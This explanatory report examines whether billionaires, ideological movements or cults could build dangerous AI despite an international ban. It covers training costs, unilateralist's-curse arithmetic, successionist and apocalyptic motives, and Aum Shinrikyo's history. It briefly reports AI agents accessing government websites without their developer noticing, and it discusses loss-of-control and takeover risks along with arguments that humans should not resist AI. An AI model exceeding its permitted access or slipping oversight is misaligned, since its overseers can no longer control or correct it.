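# Could a Billionaire, a Movement or a Cult Build Dangerous AI?

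## What does it mean for private people to build dangerous AI?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the most capable AI systems. Some researchers and officials think this work is dangerous enough that governments should limit it by agreement, much as they limit nuclear weapons. The agreements they propose deal mainly with states and large firms. If one of those agreements got governments and the large laboratories to stop, could a billionaire or a devoted group of believers carry on alone?

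A "private builder" is any person or group that tries to make a dangerous AI system without acting for a state. Rich founders and violent groups have both tried ambitious engineering before. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek started with a founder's money and build AI legally. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used its money and scientists to develop weapons. How far a private builder could get depends first on what the work involves.

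### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, so the standard keeps rising. Building one starts with data, and much of the work at this stage is routine labour. Developers and hired workers collect text, images and code from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from.

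The next stage is pre-training. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. This takes an enormous amount of computing work, or compute, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

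The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, developers train it on worked examples of the tasks they care about and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training but far more skilled labour. Developers now replace some of that labour with synthetic data (examples generated by other models). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than to making models bigger. Finally, engineers connect the model to software that lets it browse, remember and act.

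This sequence leaves out most of the computing bill. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer pays for smaller trial runs, synthetic data and whole models that are never released. Together with the final run, these make up the developer's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share of this spending. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong, and Denain and Wu compared those sums with the likely training cost of the models each firm released about a quarter later. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. At OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, they took 9.6%.

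By those numbers, a private builder who budgets only for the final run will run out of money long before reaching it. But most of the money buys knowledge of what works, and a latecomer might get that knowledge from publications, rumours, or training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). If latecomers do save this way, final runs should take a larger share of their spending than of a leader's. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide error bars on each.

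The size of the final run is also an unreliable measure of the whole effort. Epoch AI, the research organisation for which Denain and Wu were writing, estimates that OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5's final run than on GPT-4.5's, though the whole effort behind GPT-5 was probably larger. A frontier training effort therefore means everything that goes into a frontier model: chips, power, data, staff, experiments and the final run.

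### Two senses of "dangerous"

A model can be dangerous because it helps its owner cause mass harm. General-purpose systems can already give expert-level laboratory instructions relevant to biological and chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. A private builder who trained a model from scratch could leave those safeguards out.

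The other danger is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A builder who wants only good things could still produce a system that works against people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that training sets a model's hundreds of billions of weights automatically, rather than engineers writing its behaviour line by line. No one can inspect those weights and confidently predict what the model would do in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them to give it a particular goal.

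Researchers disagree about how likely that is. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, and they think humanity could probably survive even terrible misuse but not a takeover by AI systems. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at every task, though most respondents put the chance lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time could not pose the risk. Later events have weakened that reassurance a little. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the American securities regulator in mid-2026 without the company noticing.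 Nobody lost control permanently, but OpenAI is one of the best-staffed AI developers, and a private builder would probably have fewer people monitoring its systems.

The two dangers also require different levels of capability. A group that wants help with a weapon needs a model only as capable as the first one that could give that help, and that level stays fixed as the frontier advances. Loss of control is mainly a worry about systems at or beyond the frontier, so a builder would have to keep up with the leading developers to cause it.

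### Three kinds of private builder

The lawful founder has a mission, obeys the law and works in the open. The mission often includes a belief about rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer thinks its competitors are less careful about safety and concludes that the safest course is to build advanced AI first. But several developers can believe this about one another at once, and all of them then speed up. Fatalism is a related reason for joining the race. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has indicated he takes part because the race would happen without him.

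The unilateralist also means well, but goes ahead alone with something that most informed people think nobody should do, in this case by defying a ban. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed why such a person tends to turn up in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, *N* people can each take some step, and each honestly estimates its value to the world, with random errors. The step's true value, *V*, is negative. Each person wrongly judges it positive with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, *p* is about 16%. The chance of a mistaken go-ahead is then about half with four people and 97% with twenty. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody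 in the model is selfish or biased.

In one of their historical cases, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin acted on his own judgment. In 1859 he brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done this but had not. The rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

The model assumes that people err independently, but billionaires who read the same essays and talk to the same researchers will not, which lowers the effective *N*. Cost lowers it too, because very few people can pay for a frontier training effort, and the curse gets worse as the price falls. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that the historical record does not support the case against acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. This is a fair point about most unilateral acts, but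 it carries less weight for an act that could end in permanent loss of control, because the historical record includes only risks that people survived.

The destructive group wants the harm itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) gives the examples of apocalyptic terrorists, who believe the world must perish in order to be saved, and future ecoterrorists. Most groups of this kind would use AI for advice on some other weapon. They might not need to train anything, and using a system is far easier than making one. *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council in November 2026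 that military AI was within reach of non-state armed groups. He was talking about the use of AI for intelligence and targeting.

A lawful founder who owns a data centre when a ban takes effect can become a unilateralist just by keeping it running, without changing anything about the work. Such a founder would already have the chips and staff that a destructive group would have to gather from scratch.

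### What a builder needs

A billionaire, a movement and a cult all need a lasting motive. A frontier effort takes years, and the people in it have to keep believing in it while outsiders tell them to stop.

Private people need money to build dangerous AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the leading companies spend far more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

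Private builders need chips, and money alone may not get them. Analysts usually measure chip capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a processor made by the American firm Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so a hundred thousand would have cost about $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Very few firms can make such chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the controlled goods for nuclear programmes have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A builder can also rent chips, but the owner can then ask questions.

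Private builders need skilled people, and Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands worldwide have the skills to advance frontier research. Most of them have well-paid jobs, so a recruiter has to give them a reason to leave.

Finally, a builder has to work either legally or in secret. A lawful founder can advertise jobs, sign a power contract and borrow against the business. Someone who breaks a ban has to hide the building, the electricity use, the chip purchases and the payroll, and has to trust every employee not to talk. So a fortune that would easily pay for a legal laboratory might be far too small to pay for a hidden one.

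### Restraint regimes and the people outside them

A restraint regime is an agreement among states, backed by domestic laws, that forbids or limits AI training above some level. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which states restrict new training runs after a rogue AI system kills hundreds of people. The restriction could be anything from a slowdown to a full stop. Most designs measure the level in training compute, because compute requires large, costly and visible equipment.

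Even with that visibility, private builders may not be a minor problem under a ban. Belfield argued in 2024 that a regime could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, since by 2030 the largest training runs would require hundreds of billions of dollars, which no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise. But this shows only that outsiders cannot match the leaders while the leaders keep scaling up. Under a ban the leaders stop, so a private builder has a fixed target to reach. Belfield also grants that better algorithms, or training across scattered machines, would weaken the argument.

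Scher and colleagues expect algorithms to improve, citing an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over ten years that compounds to a factor of about 59,000, so a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 2 × 10^21, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. The trend would slow if most researchers stopped work, so Scher and colleagues want a regime that restricts research as well as training. They also want it to cover every country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

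A ban that binds only states and large firms leaves everyone else free, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that one of them will build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues say their agreement might have to last for decades, until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke looked for a model in earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found none that specified when its own purpose would be fulfilled. However the end date is decided, the ban fails if a private builder succeeds even once before then. If the chance of a breakthrough by some private builder were just 1% a year, the chance of at least one over thirty years would be about one in four.

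No such regime exists at the end of 2026. In November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but the Associated Press report on the agreement mentions no limit on training (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Also in September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen points out that it names no public authority to receive reports or punish a breach.

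AI companies have begun to talk about limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, OpenAI's leaders said there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On the same day, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). The delay is one firm's choice about one model, and Guterres had already warned in September that isolated and unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

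Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, place extra duties on developers of the largest models, but there is generally no ban today on a rich founder training a frontier model. A unilateralist who defies such a ban is therefore still hypothetical. Evidence about how such a person would fare has to come from lawful founders, who had no need to hide, and from violent groups, which were mostly trying to build something else.

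## Who would want to build it?

People could set out to build a dangerous AI system for different reasons, and most of the reasons they have given so far are not hostile. Some founders think AI will be safer if they build it themselves. Others think slowing technology down does more harm than the technology could. A few thinkers would be content to see AI take over from humanity, one engineer founded a church devoted to AI, and a very small number of people have wanted humanity to end.

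### Founders and accelerationists

Benevolent preemption starts from distrust of rivals. One founder, Amodei, expresses that distrust in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that the worst AI companies "can still be a danger to everyone", however careful the best ones are. He adds that many of the companies that safety rules would apply to do not believe AI could escape human control.

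Amodei concludes that only legislation can solve the problem. His essay even lists AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that lead in AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Amodei asks for rules, but the same distrust could lead another founder to break a ban. To a founder who expects rivals to cheat, obeying would seem to give the careless ones a head start.

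Accelerationists, who hold that nobody should slow technological progress, object to the rules themselves. The American investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI would cause deaths, and that failing to save people whom AI could have saved was a form of murder. Someone who took that literally might feel obliged to ignore a ban. Andreessen himself campaigns against restrictions and invests in lawful companies, which is very different from running a hidden data centre.

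### People who would welcome a successor

Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The best-known scientist with views of this kind is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning. In *The future of AI*, a February talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". Sutton wrote in the abstract that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

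Sutton bases this on four predictions, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports from an earlier speech: the world will not agree on a common view, people will eventually create true intelligence, that intelligence will surpass today's humans, and power will flow to the most intelligent agents. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also made a moral argument, telling an audience that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that humans should not resist the rise of AI.

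None of this expresses a wish to hurt anyone. In the speech that the Shanghai Municipal Government covered, Sutton said that AI and human flourishing could both come from "decentralized cooperation".

Daniel Faggella hosts a podcast called *The Trajectory*. The page for his *Unfolding New Paradigms of Posthuman Intelligence* introduces a series about the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The podcast's thirtieth episode, *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, was still about how people should "define and create a worthy successor". The word "worthy" suggests that some successors would be unworthy, so a builder who agreed with Faggella would have a reason to be careful about which one to make.

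Successionism could still make a private builder more dangerous, because it removes a reason to stop. Most people would be frightened if they came to believe that their system might escape control, but a committed successionist might think the project was working. Sutton's political views also conflict with any regime for restraining AI. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes Sutton's remark that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", which Sutton urges people to resist. This is a political position, and neither Sutton nor Faggella has proposed breaking a ban.

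Religious reverence for AI has led to even less. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future. In its tax filings, the church gave its purpose as the worship of a godhead based on AI, and on its website it looked forward to a peaceful transition from a planet run by people to one run by people and machines. Levandowski closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave away its funds of about $175,000, which would have bought five or six H100 chips at 2025 prices. The church relaunched in 2023.

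### Sects, and people who want humanity to end

In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres, who used to publish as Phil Torres, asks who would press a "doomsday button" in a future where everyone has access to one. To cause human extinction on purpose, a person has to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Those two conditions exclude nearly all states and political terrorists, who want to rule people or liberate them and so need them alive.

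Most apocalyptic sects do not want to kill both themselves and everyone else. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997, expecting to board a spacecraft, but they did not attack anyone else. The Islamic State's followers look forward to a final battle that they expect to win. Aum Shinrikyo taught that its own members would survive Armageddon. Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's, but warned that one could still emerge. An AI system beyond anyone's control would kill believers along with everybody else, so a sect that wanted to build one would have to think that the system would act in its favor.

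In 2016, Torres listed five possible destroyers: superintelligent AI itself, individuals with private grudges, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. In a later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres added negative utilitarians, who think that the only aim of morality is to reduce suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view seems to recommend a painless end to humanity, since nobody can suffer if nobody exists.

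*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) sorts people by goal, because motives alone do not show what weapon someone would look for. It lists four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Goals are also more useful than motives for judging who would build dangerous AI. Someone who wants a war needs a way to provoke one, and training a frontier AI model would be a slow and expensive way to do it. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician who sent bombs by post in a campaign against industrial society, would have had to build one of that society's most advanced products to use AI against it. Only someone who wants extinction has an obvious use for an AI system that nobody can control.

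Even then, people who hold the belief usually aren't violent. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement thinks the Earth would be better off without people, but it rejects violence and coercion. James Lee, who also wanted people to stop having children, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and demanded different television programmes before police killed him. Torres says Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. But this is a guess that can't be checked, and many people who say extreme things would hesitate over a real button. It is also possible to underestimate how many people want everyone dead. Knutsson noted that a list of people who had expressed a wish to kill everyone leaves out anyone who holds such a view and keeps quiet.

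### Malevolence and fanaticism

Some researchers focus on character instead. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators contributed to some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that similar people with access to advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival or cause suffering on a huge scale. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* adds Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, to the list of traits. Malevolent people generally want to be in charge, so they would want AI that obeys them. Ambitious people with these traits may also be overrepresented among the rich and powerful.

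Later work has shifted its focus from personality to belief. *David Althaus's Shortform* distinguishes sadists, who enjoy making people suffer, from fanatics, who may think it is morally right to make wrongdoers suffer and can come to include most of humanity among the wrongdoers. According to the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, followers of destructive ideologies are certain that they are right, divide people into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means. Of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, the essay blames eight largely on fanaticism, among them the Second World War and the Taiping Rebellion.

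According to a reply in the discussion under the fanaticism essay, fanatics are more dangerous than "pure conquerors" because someone who only wants power can still change their mind or bargain. Fanatics can also recruit talented engineers, since a cause can persuade people to work for years for low pay, whereas a sadist has little to offer them. But Hitler, Stalin and Mao commanded states, and the Taiping rebels had an army. These historical cases show what fanatics do with power they already have, and are weak evidence about whether a private group of fanatics could create a new technology.

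### The apocalyptic residual

The wish to destroy may be rare, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" of people willing to cause mass destruction. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. The estimate is his judgment, and no survey supports it. The danger comes from those who also have the means. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions from a single release. If such a weapon existed, some group would probably use it within a few years.

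Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing people it would take to destroy civilisation with a future weapon. It could be one or thousands, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. There are log₁₀(8,000) ≈ 3.9 of these steps between one person and 8,000. Halving the group removes log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.3 of a step, or about 8% of the risk. Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, is more hopeful and proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation.

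Bostrom makes an exception for technologies that only a small, identifiable group can use at first, because screening the people who work in a particular kind of laboratory could then do real good. Frontier AI is in that position today, since very few people can direct a frontier training effort. For the same reason, its builders may not come from the apocalyptic residual. If only a few thousand people have the means, probably none of them has a motive that one person in a million holds, but some will have motives that are common.

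### Mistakes by people who mean well

Good intentions combined with bad judgment are far more common than the wish to destroy. They are also dangerous because of the unilateralist's curse: the more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one will do so by mistake. Suppose 100 people could each build a dangerous system in defiance of a ban. Each thinks carefully about whether this would be good for the world, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it would. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

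An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists applies the same arithmetic to accidents. If 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, the chance of disaster within the decade would be about 99%.

The 63% chance falls if people copy one another. If all 100 relied on the same forecast and made the same mistake, the chance that someone acted would be 1%. If they fell into ten circles whose members always agreed, it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. But the expected number of people who go ahead is one in all three cases, so shared errors make a breach less likely but lead to more builders at once when one happens. Experts do share errors, as they did before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Bostrom recounts that the scientists assumed only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion, so they expected a yield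 of about 6 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

The calculation also assumes that the 100 are a random sample of careful people, which they would not be. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people lack the means to act because they decided long ago that acting would be wrong. Someone who thought frontier AI too dangerous in 2020 probably does not own a data centre now. The owners are mostly people who wanted to build frontier AI, and their chance of misjudging a ban could be well above 1%.

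Restraint from other people lowers the chance that someone gets through, but it has to be strong to make that chance small. If something such as a refusal by staff or a visit from the police stops half of those who decide to go ahead, the chance falls from 63% to 39%. If it stops nine in ten, the chance is still almost 10%.

A thoughtful builder could also exercise self-restraint. The problem resembles one in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Sensible bidders therefore bid less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the equivalent adjustment for unilateral acts in a simple case, where the true value of the act and each person's error both vary around zero with a standard deviation of one. If only one person could act, they should go ahead whenever they estimate the act's value to be above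 zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1. Someone who finds that they alone are in favour should therefore treat this as evidence that they are wrong.

Whole professions have sometimes managed this. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. They shared a profession and could talk to one another. Conformity also has drawbacks, since the majority can be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest imagining a wider vote that includes outsiders, many of whom might have supported the leak. A billionaire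 who defied an AI treaty would find it harder to claim outsiders' support, because they would bear the risk if the system escaped control.

### Multiplying means by motive

The expected number of builders is the number of people who could build dangerous AI multiplied by the share who would. Nobody has measured that share, so the figures below are illustrative.

| Share of able people who are willing | Expected builders if 20 people are able | Expected builders if 3,000 people are able |
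|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.003 |

In the middle row, if only the 20 richest people in the world could pay, the expected number of builders is 0.02, and the chance of at least one is about 2%. If 3,000 people could pay, roughly every billionaire, the expected number is 3 and the chance of at least one is about 95%. The share of people who would want to build it is the same in both columns, so a fall in the price of the work would be enough to make an unlikely event very likely.

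The bottom row uses Bostrom's minimum figure for the apocalyptic residual. Even if 3,000 people could build dangerous AI, the expected number who want to destroy civilisation would be 0.003. On these numbers, rich people who think they are helping should be a much greater concern for a restraint regime.

Multiplying in this way assumes that people with the means are neither more nor less likely than others to have the motive. That is doubtful for founders, who often became able to build AI because they wanted to. People with the means may also be less likely than others to be destroyers.

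### Do ability and destructive intent meet in one person?

Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to cause mass harm "may even be negatively correlated". In his example, someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person rarely wants to kill strangers at the risk of their own future. The people who do want to are more often unstable or isolated, and lack the scientific skill to do it.

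Amodei names the exceptions. Kaczynski evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas. Of the two individuals, Ivins is the more worrying precedent for AI because he worked with anthrax professionally. The equivalent would be a hostile employee at a frontier AI laboratory, who would not need to build a dangerous AI.

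Failures of skill are easier to find. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 planned a massacre on the scale of the Oklahoma City bombing. As Torres recounts, they turned propane tanks into bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. The bombs did not explode, and the pair killed thirteen people.

Few attackers on record have come closer to wanting humanity to end than Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old who drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without their consent and that not existing is best. In a recording quoted in the AI Incident Database, he accepted the label "pro-mortalist" and spoke of making death come sooner.

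Bartkus had a garage, a car and one alleged helper, Daniel Park. Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reported that prosecutors accused Park of supplying 270 pounds of a chemical used in explosives, and that he died in custody weeks after being charged. The explosion wrecked the clinic, injured four people and killed only Bartkus. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) adds that no embryos were damaged. Records show that Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosives, but it is unclear whether the answers made any difference.

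These cases fit Amodei's claim, but they are few and not a fair sample. Investigators learn about people who act, but hear much less about capable people who have the motive and are still waiting. Amodei also notes that skilled attackers are harder to catch.

Amodei's larger worry is that AI will break the correlation by giving a disturbed loner an expert's abilities. Amodei says the best objection is that most such people lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with an AI system to guide them. He replies that ideological terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have shown plenty of patience, and that the combination has to occur only once. That is a strong reply for biological weapons, but a frontier training effort is different because it also requires a hundred thousand chips and the money to power them, which good advice does not provide.

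An organisation does not need one person to have both the ability and the intent. A leader with the intent can recruit followers with the skills, and those followers may not learn what the work is for until they have given up their careers and friends to do it.

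## What did Aum Shinrikyo have, and what did it manage to make?

Aum Shinrikyo had a leader who wanted a catastrophe and followers with the scientific training to attempt one. It is probably the best-documented private group to have tried to build weapons of mass destruction. Its members killed people with nerve gas, but most of what they tried to make did not work.

Much of the evidence comes from the cult's members. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began interviewing those held in a Tokyo prison in 2008. *オウム真理教* (the cult's name in Japanese; Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) lists 25 interviews with six people, some of them on death row. Two men, the chemist Masami Tsuchiya and the doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa, gave 20 of them. The prison allowed at most an hour per interview and no recordings, and the men were recalling events from about fifteen to twenty years earlier. Seiichi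 Endo, who ran the biological programme, declined to talk.

The courts are the other main source, but they examined only some of what the cult did. *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, summarises the 13 cases in which judges convicted the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. Prosecutors limited the number of charges to speed up the trial, and none of these cases concerns a biological attack.

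### From yoga studio to doomsday cult

Asahara, whose original name was Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up in a poor family, blind in one eye and with little sight in the other. He became an acupuncturist, failed to get into university, and in 1982 paid a fine for breaking Japan's law on medicines. In 1984 he opened a small yoga studio in Tokyo. The next year a magazine about the paranormal printed a photograph that seemed to show him floating cross-legged in the air, which brought him many new pupils. He began to say he had a mission to save the world. His most committed followers became monks and nuns, which meant cutting ties with their families and giving the group everything they owned.

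Aum had about 1,300 members in mid-1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989, of whom 390 were monks and nuns. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek's review of the Danzig interviews. Bleek had worked on the early stages of the project.

In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could prevent. As the group grew, he taught that it was inevitable and that only members would survive, and finally that they should cause it themselves.

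The killing started before that last step. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a religious exercise, and Asahara had senior members burn the body in secret because a scandal could have harmed Aum's application for legal status as a religion. A friend of the dead man knew about the cover-up and wanted to leave, so senior members strangled him in February 1989. Asahara then began to preach that an enlightened person could kill someone for the good of that person's soul. In November, six of his followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

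In February 1990 Asahara and 24 other members stood for parliament. They campaigned with songs and papier-mâché masks of Asahara's face, and he predicted victory. All 25 lost, and Asahara got only 1,783 of about 500,000 votes in his district. The campaign cost about $7 million.

Bleek thinks this humiliation triggered the cult's change from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. But Fumihiro Joyu, a senior member, told Danzig's team that Asahara had already decided in 1989 to hasten Armageddon, and had told Joyu to prepare to turn the religious organisation into an army. Joyu said the election offered a chance to take power peacefully first, and that Asahara reasoned a defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with destruction. Within weeks of the election, the cult was brewing what it thought was poison.

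### Money, property and foreign connections

Estimates of the cult's wealth differ by a factor of five. One of its leaders claimed it was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995. The Japanese government put its assets at more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). A glossary published alongside Bleek's review gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion.

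All three are estimates of total wealth, so they don't show how much the cult could spend. Much of that wealth was property; the government listed 16 sites in 11 prefectures. But the cult also had plenty of cash. Police found about $7 million and 10 kilograms of gold in one building, and Nakagawa recalled that in the early 1990s the cult had as much money as it needed.

Some of this came from followers' savings and homes. Members could also rent headgear that supposedly matched their brainwaves to Asahara's, for $10,000 a month, or buy a small bottle of his bathwater for $20. The cult ran computer shops, noodle restaurants, a fitness club, a telephone dating service and a babysitting firm, and it had a tea plantation in Sri Lanka. The computer business was large. Japanese newspapers reported that it paid a supplier in Taiwan about $300 million over three years, although its profit can't be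 worked out from that figure. The cult also got $7 million or $8 million from the village of Namino, which bought back the land where the cult had built a commune without permission, after a long fight.

Aum had more followers in Russia than in Japan. Officials and other experts told the subcommittee's staff that worldwide membership was between 40,000 and 60,000, though other estimates are as low as 20,000. In March 1992 Asahara flew to Moscow with 300 followers and met senior politicians. Kiyohide Hayakawa, who managed the cult's land and purchases, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995 and helped buy a Soviet-made military helicopter, which passed through Japanese customs in 1994.

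How much help Russians gave is much less certain. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations went to Moscow and confirmed that an employee of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, belonged to the cult. They could not confirm press reports that a senior security official had taken money from the cult. The reported sums ranged from $500,000 to $100 million, which suggests that nobody knew the true figure.

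In 1993, the cult set up two front companies in Australia and used one to buy a 500,000-acre sheep farm about 375 miles from Perth for roughly $400,000. The land had a known uranium deposit. In Japan, other front companies ordered chemicals.

### The scientists and engineers

The cult gave itself ministries modelled on those of the Japanese government. Its ministry of science and technology reportedly had more than 300 members, but far fewer people led the weapons work. Danzig and colleagues identify six senior members deeply involved in the biological and chemical programmes. Many of the others who helped probably didn't know what they were making.

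All six had studied science, engineering or medicine. Hideo Murai, the science minister, had a physics degree from Osaka University and had worked in research at Kobe Steel. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Endo had trained in veterinary science and then done graduate research on viruses, and Nakagawa had practised as a doctor for about a year. Hayakawa had worked for a large construction company. When the main weapons work began in 1993, Hayakawa was in his forties and the others were about 35 or younger.

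The sixth was Joyu. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described him as a former engineer at Japan's space agency with a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Danzig's team says his degree was in telecommunications and he left the agency after one month. Inside the cult, he worked mainly on publicity and the Russian branch. Neither account mentions an attempt to build an AI system.

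The six were impressive recruits for a sect, but they were junior. None had run a weapons programme, and few had spent long in the jobs they left. The cult also had members at large electronics and chemical companies. The Japanese armed forces admitted that about 20 of their current and former personnel had joined, though the subcommittee suspected the number was higher.

### The biological programme

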